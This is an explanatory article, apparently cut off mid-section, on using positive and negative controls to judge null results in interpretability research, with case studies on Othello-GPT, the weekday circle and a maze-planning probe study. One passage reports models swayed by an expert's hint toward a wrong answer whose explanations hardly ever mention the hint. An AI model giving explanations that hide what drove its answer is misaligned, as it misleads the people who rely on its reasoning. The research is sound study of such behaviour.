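# Positive controls in interpretability research: choosing tasks where a model is known to represent the target structure

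## What a positive control is and why null results need one

Interpretability research studies what information a neural network holds while it processes an input, and which steps lead from that input to the output. Its methods search a network for some *target structure*, which may be a variable (whose turn it is in a game), a geometry (the days of the week arranged in a circle) or a computation (copying a name from earlier in a text). When the search finds nothing, the network may lack the structure, or the method may have missed it. A *positive control* is a test case in which the experimenter already knows that the structure is present, so a working method should find it. A *negative control* is a test case in which the structure is absent or the experimenter has destroyed it, so a sound method should not find it.

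Laboratories have long used both positive and negative controls. The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) copies a chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to detect, which makes it a standard test for viruses. In *Bacterial and Viral Pathogens with One Health Relevance in Invasive Raccoons*, a survey of raccoons in southwest Germany, the researchers included at least one positive control in every run, along with a negative control of water free of genetic material. One laboratory also added a known piece of RNA to each sample. If neither the virus nor the added RNA showed up, the researchers assumed that something had blocked the reaction or that the extraction had gone wrong, rather than concluding that the sample contained no virus. In *High Prevalence of Multi-Viral Co-Infections and Low Rabies Seropositivity in Stray Cats*, a run is valid only if the positive control gives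 a signal and the negative control gives none.

In interpretability, a positive control is a task, or a whole model, for which other evidence already shows that the network represents the target structure. For a negative control, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a network that keeps its architecture but has lost the computation under study.

### The methods and what they read

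For each input, every layer of a neural network computes a vector of numbers, the *activations*. A language model computes one vector per layer for every token (a word or a piece of a word). In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) recorded 62 vectors of 5,376 numbers each from Gemma 4 31B, a Google language model, at the last position before the model's answer.

A *probe* is a small classifier or regressor trained on labeled data to read a variable from a model's activations. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activations. Sion's linear probes were 97% to 100% accurate, depending on the layer, at predicting which of two actions Gemma would pick.

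A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that learns, without labels, to approximate activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) used SAEs trained on small open language models from the Pythia family. Their dictionaries had eight times as many features as the activation vector had dimensions, and they recovered 93 to 99% of the variance in the activations using 32 features at a time. The researcher still has to work out what each feature represents, for example by looking at the words that activate it.

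An *intervention* is a deliberate change to activations, made to see whether the output changes as predicted. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a neuron that is active on the word "blue". If the neuron corresponds to the concept, raising its activation should push the model's output towards blue things, and lowering it should push the output away from them.

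A *circuit* is the set of model components and connections that carries out a particular computation. The standard example is the induction head circuit, in which two attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) continue a repeated pattern. Suppose a text contains "Anna Berg" and later "Anna" again. The first head records at the position of "Berg" that the previous word was "Anna". When "Anna" appears again, the second head uses this record to locate "Berg" and copies it, so the model predicts "Berg" as the next word.

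### Three readings of a null result

Any of these methods can produce a *null result*, such as a probe that does no better than guessing, a dictionary with no matching feature, or an intervention with no effect. Three explanations fit such a result equally well.

1. The model lacks the structure.
2. The model has the structure, but the method cannot detect it in this form, at this place or with this much data.
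3. The pipeline is broken. The researcher has read the wrong position, say, or scrambled the labels, and the score has nothing to do with the model.

*Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), a paper on models of emotion in audio, points out that failure of the measurement and absence of the effect "produce the same number", so a researcher cannot tell from the score alone which one occurred.

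Sion's study is an unusually good example because Sion got repeated null results and checked each time which kind it was. The test problems are small mazes written out as text. Two actions, A and B, each lead down a branch of named states towards rewards, and the model must answer with the letter of the better action. Sion wanted to know whether the activations just before the answer contain the path that the model is about to reject. A separate program traced every path exactly to supply the ground truth. The model also had to be able to do the task, so Sion dropped a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, which chose correctly in only 9 of 16 two-step problems, while Gemma got 60 out of 60.

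The first probe had to identify the state two steps down the rejected branch from six candidates, and a pair of matched problems counted as correct only if the probe got both right. It succeeded on 2.0% of 293 unseen pairs, compared with 1/36, or about 2.8%, for blind guessing. A simple decoder that used no activations, only seven features of the text and the model's own answer, reached 19.5%. The probe's result was a clear null, which could mean either that the activations did not make the rejected state accessible or that the probe could not read what was there.

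Sion then tried the same kind of probe on a much easier target, labels printed in the prompt, and it could not read those either. The design represented each candidate by a fixed vector for its label, taken out of context, and these vectors did not let the probe reliably tell labels apart. The first null result therefore gave no information about rejected paths.

A repaired probe identified the rejected state in about 0.69 of pairs. But another decoder scored 0.818 by identifying the state on the chosen branch and then taking the only other candidate. Success on that task would therefore have shown nothing about the rejected path in particular, so Sion built new pairs of mazes in which elimination could not work. In the first run on these, the probe scored 0.479 on the rejected branch, where chance is 0.50. This time Sion included a positive control, which tested whether the same probe could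 pick out the first state on the chosen branch from twelve candidates. The probe scored 0.399 on the control, below the threshold of 0.80 that Sion had set beforehand, so Sion classed the null result as inconclusive.

With more data and a layer selected by its score on the control, the control score rose to 0.886. A second control, the continuation of the chosen branch, scored 0.756. The rejected branch scored 0.521 (p = 0.18). Chance alone would produce a score at least that high about 18% of the time, and Sion's verdict was "not detected".

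The passed controls ruled out most of the third explanation by showing that recording, labelling and training all worked, at least in the parts that the control and the target share. They also ruled out the strongest version of the second, that the probe could read nothing of this sort. Two possibilities remain. Gemma may not represent the rejected continuation, or it may represent it in a form that is harder for this probe to read than the chosen continuation's. Sion likewise warns that a probe that passes its control might not detect every form the target could take.

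A broken pipeline is dangerous when it runs without crashing and returns a plausible number. One of Sion's recording runs stopped at start-up because of a wrong file path, so it produced no data that could mislead anyone. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) collects six failures that did return plausible numbers. In one, a calculation of each attention head's contribution leaves out a normalisation step and overstates the contribution about threefold. In another, an intervention acts on an outcome that is already at its maximum, and the measured effects have erratic signs.

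Reblitz-Richardson wanted to know whether other directions lay inside a three-dimensional subspace of activations associated with moral content in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open language model. As a positive control, he held out known moral directions one at a time and measured how strongly each projected onto the subspace. At the last token before the model's reply, they scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below the threshold of 0.557 set by random directions matched to the spread of the activations. Since directions that belonged to the subspace fell below the threshold, a low score for another direction could not show that it lay outside.

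This happens because the activations at that position vary in only about 14.7 effective dimensions, so a typical direction projects onto a three-dimensional subspace at about √(3/14.7) ≈ 0.45, regardless of what it represents. A low score there cannot show that a direction lies outside the subspace. The same control behaved normally at positions inside the text of the request, where the activations vary in many more dimensions. Passing a control at one position therefore does not validate the measurement at another, and the control has to be run where the conclusion applies. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* applies the same rule to individuals and groups. It required its controls to succeed for each person, because a control can pass on average even when the measurement fails for some people.

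### How much a null result is worth

A short calculation shows what is at stake in the second explanation. Let *p* be the probability, before the test, that the structure is present. Let *s* be the method's *sensitivity*, the probability that it detects the structure when the structure is there, and let *f* be its false-positive rate, the probability that it reports the structure when there is none. A null can come about in two ways. Either the structure is present and the method misses it, which has probability *p*(1 − *s*), or the structure is absent and the method correctly reports nothing, which has probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*). The probability that the structure is present after a null is the first as a share of both:

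$$P(\text{present} \mid \text{null}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

Take *p* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.05. With a sensitivity of 0.95, the formula gives 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.475), or 5%. With a sensitivity of 0.30 it gives 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.475), or about 42%. The first null nearly settles the matter. The second barely moves an even bet. These numbers are illustrative and describe no particular method, but the pattern holds for other starting points too:

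| Probability before the test | *s* = 0.95 | *s* = 0.80 | *s* = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6% | 2% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 17% | 42% |
| 0.9 | 32% | 65% | 87% |

In the bottom row, where there was good reason to expect the structure, there is still about a one in three chance that the structure is there even after a sensitive method finds nothing.

Statisticians express the strength of such evidence as a Bayes factor, the number by which a result multiplies the odds of one hypothesis against another. For a null result, the factor in favour of absence is (1 − *f*)/(1 − *s*), which is 19 in the first example and about 1.4 in the second. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of "null results"*, cite the conventional thresholds of 3 for "substantial" and 10 for "strong" evidence, and treat a factor close to 1 as evidence for neither side. At *f* = 0.05, a method needs a sensitivity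 of about 0.68 to reach a factor of 3 and about 0.91 to reach 10.

Published null results often fail to show that an effect is absent. Pawel and colleagues reanalyzed 15 effects that a large replication project in cancer biology had treated as null results. The project counted 11 of them as successfully replicated because neither the original study nor the replication had found a significant effect. When Pawel and colleagues checked whether both studies confined the effect to a generous range around zero, only 4 of the 15 passed. Only one had a Bayes factor above 3 in favor of no effect in both studies.

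In interpretability research, a passed control can mislead because it measures the method's sensitivity to the control, while the *s* in the formula is its sensitivity to the target. Suppose a method detects an easy, prominent variable 95% of the time but a fainter one only 30% of the time. A researcher who gets a null result on the fainter variable and uses 0.95 for *s* will report a 5% chance that the variable is present, when the correct figure is 42%. She won't be able to see the error in her data, since the control passed.

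Sion's positive control shows how easily the figure could move. Reading the same label in the same kind of maze, the probe scored 0.399 at one layer, 0.752 at another and 0.886 after training on more examples. If performance shifts that much for a single variable within a single task, there is little reason to assume that it stays put when the variable changes. (Nor is 0.886 itself a value of *s*. It is the share of labels read correctly; a value of *s* would take many tests with structure of known strength and a count of the detections.)

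Sion estimated the sensitivity of one test and decided on that basis not to run it. The data hinted that the rejected branch had an advantage of about 0.02 over guessing. If that advantage was real, a confirmatory study on some 600 new families of mazes would have had only about a 0.35 probability of detecting it. With an even prior, and with Sion's one-sided threshold of 0.025 as *f*, another null result would have left a 40% chance that the effect was real.

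*Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* shows how to strengthen a null result without fully measuring *s*. Removing artefacts from its physiological recordings measurably raised the sensitivity to a known effect, but the effect being sought did not grow. That is better evidence than a single passed control, though it still assumes that removing artefacts would have helped with both effects. The paper also recommends calculating sensitivity from the actual measurements, because a calculation from a nominal effect size can misjudge the number of observations needed by a factor of ten.

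### Why a failed detection does not show absence

One good detection at one layer is enough to show that a model represents something, provided the detection survives its negative controls. A failed probe can't show that the representation is absent, because it rules out only one combination of layer and form of encoding, and a researcher would have to rule out all of them.

In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) turns this into a rule for reporting. The study prefaced multiple-choice questions with a sentence in which an expert names a wrong option. In three models, this hint raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, yet the models' explanations hardly ever mentioned it. The study tested whether the computation that produces the explanation draws on the hint. In those three models, no test gave evidence of this that held up against its control. Eftekharizadeh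 concludes that such use is "not established" and limits that conclusion to the intervention, site, strength and outcome measure tried. The hint could still act through a different subspace, a nonlinear encoding or untested components.

Linear probes, the most common tool, can miss a variable that the model encodes nonlinearly. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting whether a model has seen its test questions in training, sums up the literature on probes by saying that a negative result is weak evidence of absence and shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the chosen point. For example, suppose two of the numbers in an activation vector are each 0 or 1, and the variable of interest is whether they are equal. The activations determine the answer, and a small nonlinear probe can learn it. But a linear probe will fail however much data it gets, because no weighted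 sum with a cut-off sorts all four combinations correctly. A similar case arose with Othello-GPT, a network trained on the moves of a board game, where researchers first recovered the state of the board with nonlinear probes.

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, states the asymmetry formally. Let φ(*x*) be the model's representation of an input *x*, and *q* a probe that reads it. If *q* returns different values for two inputs, their representations must differ, because a function cannot return two values for the same argument. But if *q* returns the same value for both, their representations may still differ. Suppose the model represents two inputs as (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the probe reads only the first number. It returns 1 both times, although the model distinguishes the inputs. When a probe returns the same value for two different representations that the model can produce,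 its output cannot show that the model fails to distinguish the corresponding inputs. Only a probe that preserves all the information in the representation could show that, and a probe that reduces 5,376 numbers to a yes or a no discards nearly all of it.

Barez and colleagues list "verifying the absence of a capability" among the jobs for which methods that look inside a model are most needed, arguing that behavioural tests can only confirm presence. By Mahran's argument, a probe that discards information has the same limitation, since it can confirm that a distinction is present but cannot prove that one is missing.

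Mahran's result is about certainty, but most research does not need certainty. A null result can still make absence probable, to the degree given by the formula, as long as the value of *s* applies to the structure in question and to the form in which the model would represent it.

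## Checking that a model represents the structure

A positive control can test a method only if the model represents the target structure, and the evidence for that has to come from something other than the method being tested. Researchers who say that a model represents a variable may be making any of three claims. The variable is *decodable* if a probe can recover its value from the activations. It is *organised as described* if the activations have the claimed form, such as a straight line, a circle or a set of separate directions. The model *uses* the variable if the model's output depends on it.

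A model can satisfy some of these claims without the others. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-2 arranges the days of the week in a circle. But GPT-2 answered only 8 of 49 prompts like "Two days from Monday is" correctly, and guessing among seven days would get about 7. The weekday can be decoded from GPT-2 and is represented in a circle, but that score is no evidence that the model uses the circle to count days. GPT-2 would be a fair control for a method that looks for circles, but a poor one for a method that looks for the computation behind an answer.

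### Five checks

The first and easiest check is whether the model can perform the task. If it fails, there is little reason to expect that it represents the variable, which is why Sion dropped Qwen3-4B from the maze study. Success alone doesn't prove much, because the model may have memorised the test items, so the test should include items it cannot have seen.

Next, the variable should follow from the input without being plainly visible in it. If it does not follow from the input, no model could work it out. If it is visible on the surface, a probe may be reading little more than the text. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measures this with two reference scores. The *floor* is the score that a classifier reaches from a simple description of the input, without the model. The *ceiling* is the best score that the full input allows. The share of the gap that a probe recovers is

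$$U = \frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Some well-known probing results look much weaker when compared with a classifier trained only on the text. Chen and colleagues trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat, a language model from Meta, and the probes were 94% to 98% accurate. Garg trained a classifier on short sequences from the text of the same conversations, and it was 92% to 98% accurate with no access to the model. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal the user's attributes. The probes' scores therefore can't show whether Llama-2-Chat represents the attributes, and the task would make a bad positive control.

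On the evidence from probes, a researcher could defend using world geography as a positive control for Llama-2, but not the geography of New York City. Gurnee and Tegmark reported that Llama-2 represents the coordinates of named places. For places around the world, letter sequences in the names alone predict the coordinates with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.61, and the published probes recover 63% to 77% of the remaining gap. For places within New York City, letter sequences alone give an R² of 0.33, while the probes score 0.22 for the smaller model and 0.36 for the larger. Borough names and street numbers could account for all of the probes' performance there.

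The probe should also do far better on the trained model than on an untrained copy with random weights. Random weights scramble the input without erasing it, and a probe trained on labels can learn part of the task from the scrambled version. Only the margin over the untrained network can reflect something that training put there. (Shuffled labels are another way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself.)

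Decodable information may still play no part in the model's output, so the next check is to change the variable's value in the activations. The researcher has to predict what output the new value should produce, because almost any large disturbance to the activations will change the output. Even a correct prediction leaves some doubt about whether the model normally uses the variable this way. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which an intervention changed the output as if a feature had changed, but worked through a pathway that was otherwise dormant.

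The last step is to check that the model represents the structure in the claimed form. A high probe score shows that the information is present in a form the probe can read, but several forms may be consistent with the same score. To choose among them, the researcher has to find a measurement whose result would differ between them. Researchers often skip this check, but it changed the accepted description of both of the field's standard examples, Othello-GPT and the weekday ring.

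### Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model, Othello-GPT, has 8 layers with activation vectors of 512 numbers. It learned to predict the next move from only the list of squares played so far, with one token per square, without being given the rules or a picture of the board.

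On games it had not seen, Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. To test for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. The error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02%.

The state of the board also meets the condition of being computable without being visible, since a short program can work it out from the moves. Occupied squares are easy to identify because their tokens have appeared in the list. The colour of a disc is harder to work out because it depends on every flip since the disc was placed. Garg gave a classifier a record of which player had placed each disc but no information about flips, and it labelled 80% of squares correctly, so only the other 20% can show that a model tracks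 flips.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, with an error rate that never fell below 20.4%, compared with 26.7% to 28.9% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which were small networks with one hidden layer, reached an error rate of 1.7% at the seventh layer but stayed at about 26% on the untrained network. The researchers concluded that the model represents the board, in a form that is "nonlinear in an essential way".

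To test whether the model uses this representation, the researchers picked a square and adjusted the activations until the nonlinear probe's output for that square changed to a different disc. They then let the model finish its computation and compared its top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. On 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, the average was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the adjustment. The impossible boards are better evidence because the model had never seen a game that led to one, so its predictions could not have come from memorized moves in similar games.

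### How the wrong labels hid a linear code

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same trained network and changed only the probe's labels. Because Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, they labeled each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white.

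| What predicts the square | Labels | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| The commonest answer for that square at that move, with no activations | black / white / empty | 61.8% |
| Linear probe | black / white / empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear probe | black / white / empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe | mine / yours / empty | 99.6% |

Whether a linear probe works can depend on whether discs are labelled by colour or by ownership. Let *c* be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let *t* be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc belongs to the current player when *c* and *t* match, so ownership is *m* = *ct*. Since *t*² = 1, we also have *c* = *mt*. Suppose the activations hold *m* along one direction and *t* along another. A linear probe can then read *m* but not *c*, because *c* is a product and a linear probe can only add. The earlier example of two numbers that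 may or may not be equal has the same obstacle. A nonlinear probe can multiply *m* and *t* to recover *c*.

The score of 75% fits this account. About 53% of squares are empty in Li and colleagues' data. A probe that classified every empty square correctly and guessed the colour of every disc at random would score about 53 + 47/2, or 76%.

Anyone who had tried only linear probes with colour labels would have reported a null result for a structure that the model does represent. Garg's floor would have made that result look more convincing, since the linear probe for colour scores 0.74 in that analysis, below the floor of 0.80. With the labels "mine" and "theirs", the linear probe scores 0.99 over a floor of 0.81 and recovers 92% of the gap. The choice of labels is therefore part of the method, and a laboratory that used Othello-GPT as a positive control but scored its results by colour would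 see a good linear method fail.

In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) found the same code. Their linear probes for "mine" and "yours" also reached 99.5% accuracy in the deeper layers, and their probes worked even on a single-layer version of Othello-GPT.

Nanda and colleagues then tested the linear form by intervention. If the model stores ownership along a direction, adding that direction to the activations should be enough to change a disc's owner. Adding it once per layer worked, leaving an average of 0.10 errors in the predicted moves, about the same as the 0.12 from the earlier, more elaborate procedure and far below the 2.72 with no intervention. Erasing a disc by pushing along the "empty" direction left only 0.02 errors.

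Nanda and colleagues also found a limit on the claim that the model uses the board. For each position, they compared the earliest layer at which the probes read all 64 squares correctly with the earliest layer at which the model's top predictions were all legal. If the model worked out the board before the moves, the board should come first. From about move 30 onwards, the legal moves often came first. Nanda and colleagues suggest that late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal, the model can rely on simpler rules that don't need the whole board. Edits to the board still worked in late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the model still used the board to some extent. But a control for a method that traces how the model gets from board to move should use positions from the first half of the game.

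### What removing a direction can show

The interventions so far show that the model responds when someone edits the board representation that the probe found. They don't show whether the model's activations contain other copies of the board, or whether the model could work without this one.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, looked for further copies of the board representation. They trained a linear probe for each square on layer 5 activations from 50,000 games, and the probes were 99.4% accurate on 10,000 other games. A linear probe that chooses among three answers depends on only two directions in the activations, which are given by the differences between its three weight vectors. When they removed both directions and retrained the probe from scratch, accuracy fell to 33%, which they describe as random. They concluded that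 the representation of the board is unique.

The fall to 33% is large, but a probe that always answered "empty" would be right about 53% of the time by Li and colleagues' count. Unless the accuracy gives equal weight to the three answers, the retrained probe failed to learn even which answer is the most common. For linear probes on an untrained network, Nanda and colleagues report a similar 34% to 37%, while Li and colleagues report 71% to 73%. The retraining therefore needs its own positive control, another variable that the same probe can still learn from the altered activations. Without one, the result is good but not conclusive evidence against a second linear copy at that layer.

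Jiang deals with whether a model needs the variable a probe reads. A common test is to remove the probe's direction, run the model and measure how far its performance drops. Researchers take a large drop as evidence that the model needed the variable, and no drop as evidence that it did not. Both conclusions assume that removing the direction removes the variable, but this can be false. Suppose a model stores a value *y* twice, so that its activations are (*y*, *y*), and the probe reads the first number. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, *y*). The old probe no longer works, but a new one can read *y* from the second number. The model's performance collapses if the rest of the model reads the first number and stays the same if it reads the second, even though *y* is still present in both cases.

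Jiang studied small models that track a running parity, a sequence of permutations or the depth of nested brackets. After one direction was removed, a retrained probe could nearly always still recover the variable, coming within 0.02 of its original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. A more thorough procedure repeatedly removes the probe's direction and retrains the probe until no linear probe beats chance or the procedure reaches a limit of 100 directions. It often removed most of the 100 directions.

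The thorough test reversed the conclusion. On parity and permutations, removing one direction had reduced the models' performance by between 0% and 4.9%. Removing the whole set lowered their accuracy above chance by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of model and task, while removing random sets of the same size lowered it by at most 3.9%. The comparison with random sets is essential because removing enough directions of any kind will break a model. On the bracket task, removing random sets of 100 directions did heavy damage, so Jiang compared the models there after removing 32.

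Othello-GPT seems to be different, since removing two directions per square was enough to make a retrained probe fail. The number of copies evidently varies by model, so researchers need to measure it in each case, and retraining the probe after the removal, as Singh and colleagues did, is the right way to do so. Their test measures what a probe can still read, but not how well the model plays without the two directions, so the evidence that Othello-GPT uses the board still comes from the edits.

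Even the thorough procedure removes only what a linear probe can detect. In one of Jiang's runs, after 23 directions were removed, a linear probe could no longer detect parity, but the model still solved the task as before. The model may have represented parity nonlinearly at that layer.

### Does an accurate probe show a coherent model of the game?

Vafa and colleagues object that a model can pass these tests without a coherent grasp of the game. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) summarises their findings on a copy of Othello-GPT trained on human championship games. This copy predicted a move after one opening that it rejected after another, even though both openings led to the same board and so allowed the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. Cao and colleagues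 take this to mean that a model can have near-perfect probe scores even when it has probably memorised the statistics of its training games.

The copy trained on random games is a better positive control. The objection, as Cao and colleagues describe it, does not apply to that copy, and their results support the distinction. Averaged over 1,000 games, the total probability it gave to illegal moves rose during the game but reached only 7.1% by the end. Linear probes on its activations could also distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, and a disc placed on an occupied square from one that trapped nothing or one played out of turn.

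In the first study, Li and colleagues had already found signs of a problem with the copy trained on championship games. It predicted an illegal move 5.17% of the time, and nonlinear probes trained to decode the board from it never got their error below 9.4%. Both figures are much worse than those for the copy trained on random games, so anyone applying the performance and decodability checks strictly would have correctly favoured the random-games copy.

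The objection holds against the broad claim that an accurate probe reveals a consistent model of the rules, but a positive control requires only that the activations contain the state of each square at the layer and positions the researcher tests. For the copy trained on random games, the evidence for this is about as strong as any in interpretability.

### The weekday ring

Engels and colleagues looked for features that no single direction can capture. They grouped an SAE's features that pointed in similar directions and examined what each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, one group placed the days of the week around a circle in calendar order. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 questions about days correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29, so unlike GPT-2, they could do the task to some extent.

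To test whether these two models use the circle, the researchers fitted a probe that maps the activations to a position on it. They then moved the position from one day to another and set the rest of the activations at that point to their average, so that no backup copy of the original day could interfere. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing all the layer's activations with those from a prompt about the other day. They also tried positions inside and outside the circle and found that the answer depended mainly on the angle.

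Engels and colleagues also tested whether positions between the seven days on the circle are meaningful. They compared how Mistral 7B represents phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The early version lay slightly towards Sunday and the late version slightly towards Tuesday, as expected if the circle represented time continuously.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, seemed to strengthen this reading. They fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven days. When they moved the activations along this curve, the model's output changed smoothly from one day to the next, whereas moving in a straight line between days produced less natural outputs. They also searched for changes to the activations that would make the output follow a smooth path,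 and found nearly the same curve. They concluded that the geometries of the activations and the behaviour reflect the same underlying organisation.

But seven points don't determine the curve between them. The fitting procedure fills in the gaps, whether or not the model ever produces activations there. *Spokes, Not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested the gaps directly in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-2 XL.

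Gupta and colleagues first repeated the movement along the curve at layer 2, which left the rest of the network to process the result. Wurgaft and colleagues had intervened at a late layer, where a change in the activations translates fairly directly into a change in the probabilities of the next word. Blending two days at that layer therefore blends the two answers, whatever the model represents. At layer 2, the output changed in steps, hardly moving while the activations were near a weekday and changing rapidly in between.

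They also measured the model's sensitivity to small changes in its activations at many points on and around the curve. Earlier work had found that a network tends to be insensitive to small changes around the activations it normally produces. Sensitivity had seven minima, one at each day of the week. The regions of low sensitivity stretched inwards and outwards from the curve, like the spokes of a wheel.

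The circle of days barely represented the time of day. Using sentences such as "It was 9 am on Monday" with 22 different hours, Gupta and colleagues reproduced the small shifts towards neighbouring days. The largest was 6.3°, while the gaps between neighbouring days ranged from 44° to 60°. If the angle represented the hour, midnight would lie about halfway between two days, about 26° from each. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of about the same size, and 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the circle.

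An intervention confirmed this. In prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the weekday's activations halfway along the curve to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A change of the same size along a direction outside the circle, the one that separates early from late, moved the prediction by one to two hours.

The gaps do not seem to represent uncertainty about the day. Gupta and colleagues tried sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the two days became closer to equally likely, the activations moved from the position of one day or the other straight towards the centre of the circle, rather than around the curve. When the days were equally likely, the average distance from the centre was 21% to 27% smaller than when the day was certain.

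Activations from ordinary text did not fill the gaps between days either. The researchers collected nearly 50,000 web page excerpts that ended in the name of a day. The activations looked widely scattered at first. The researchers then swapped the other six days into each excerpt and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions, which removes any effect the context has on all days alike. This left seven clusters, and the scatter within each day fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius, compared with a distance of 0.90 between neighbouring days.

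The sensitivity map is the weakest part of this evidence. Much of its pattern comes from the output words for the seven days, which are discrete, although some of it remained after the researchers excluded those words. They acknowledge that nobody fully understands why networks have regions of low sensitivity, or whether such regions reliably mark normal activations. The results on time of day, uncertainty and web text don't depend on the answers to those questions, and they all count against a continuous ring.

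Gupta and colleagues cite work by Feucht and colleagues as evidence that a model can arrange a cyclic concept in a circle without using the circle to compute. Engels and colleagues' interventions show that changing the position on the circle changes the answer, but not that the model gets from Monday to Wednesday by rotating through an angle.

The weekday ring is a good positive control for seven distinct states in calendar order around a circle. A method meant to find groups of related features, recover their order or identify a plane that contains them should succeed on it, as should a method that swaps one day for another. It is not a good control for a continuous curve. The points between the days have no ground truth, so scoring a method against a fitted curve would reward agreement with an interpolation and penalise a method that correctly returned seven separate clusters. A control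 for curves needs a concept that varies continuously, such as colour, which Gupta and colleagues suggest as a next test. That concept would have to pass the same tests between its known points.

### The circularity problem

Most of the verified structure in Othello-GPT now consists of directions found with linear probes, which is a problem when researchers use the model to compare methods. If they accept a control only after a linear probe has decoded the variable, every control they collect will have a linear code. Methods that find directions, including SAEs and other linear probes, will do well on these controls, but researchers won't be able to tell what a method designed for curved codes or products of variables adds.

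Controls certified by a linear probe will also overstate the method's sensitivity, just as testing on an easily detected variable overstates its sensitivity to fainter ones. Suppose models encode half of the variables of interest linearly, and a method detects 95% of those but only 20% of the rest. Its sensitivity is 95% on the certified controls but 57.5% across all the variables. Nobody knows what share of variables models encode linearly, and controls chosen this way cannot reveal it.

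Singh and colleagues fitted decision trees to describe when individual neurons in Othello-GPT become active, and compared the trees with two simpler methods. For one of the comparisons, they needed to know which squares each neuron responds to. They inferred this from linear probes, by checking which probe directions lined up with the neuron's input weights, and treated the result as "a reference ground truth". A method could score well on that comparison only by agreeing with the probes. If a neuron responded to a combination of squares that no single direction captures, a method that found the combination would have scored lower for it.

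The same study also shows a way around the problem, using two tests that don't depend on a linear probe. The trees predict the neurons' activity from the true state of the board, and for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, a tree explained more than 70% of the variance. The researchers also switched off the neurons that a tree linked to one way of making a move legal. On squares outside the centre, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases where it was legal in that way, and in 0.8% of cases where it was legal in another way.

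Interventions only partly remove this circularity. Nanda and colleagues used their linear probe to choose which direction to add, so the edit relies on the probe's assumption that the model stores the board linearly. But they judged the outcome by the rules of Othello, which don't depend on how the model stores the board, so the edits' success is independent evidence that the directions matter. It doesn't rule out an additional, nonlinear code that the probe missed.

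A nonlinear probe makes fewer assumptions about form, but it is also more able to compute the variable on its own, so comparisons with the floor and the untrained network matter more. A single nonlinear probe also can't detect every form the variable might take. Jiang cites an attempt by Ravfogel and colleagues to erase a variable so that a chosen nonlinear probe could not recover it, which did not stop other nonlinear probes from recovering it.

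In 2022, requiring a linear probe to recover the board state before accepting a model as a positive control would have excluded Othello-GPT. It would also have excluded the evidence that led researchers to the right probe labels a year later.

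## Controls from board games and language tasks

Board games make good positive controls because a short program can compute the true board after every move, which gives researchers an unambiguous label for every square in every position. In ordinary language, researchers know the right answer for only a few variables in a few kinds of sentence, and they have no complete list of what a language model ought to track.

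*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright et al., 2024) used two game models to measure how much of a known structure an SAE finds. One was Othello-GPT, and the other was a chess model with the same architecture, trained on 16 million human games in standard notation ("1. e4 e5 2. Nf3"). The chess model predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time. Linear probes can recover the board from both models' activations. The researchers trained more than 500 SAEs on each model, using activations from after the sixth layer.

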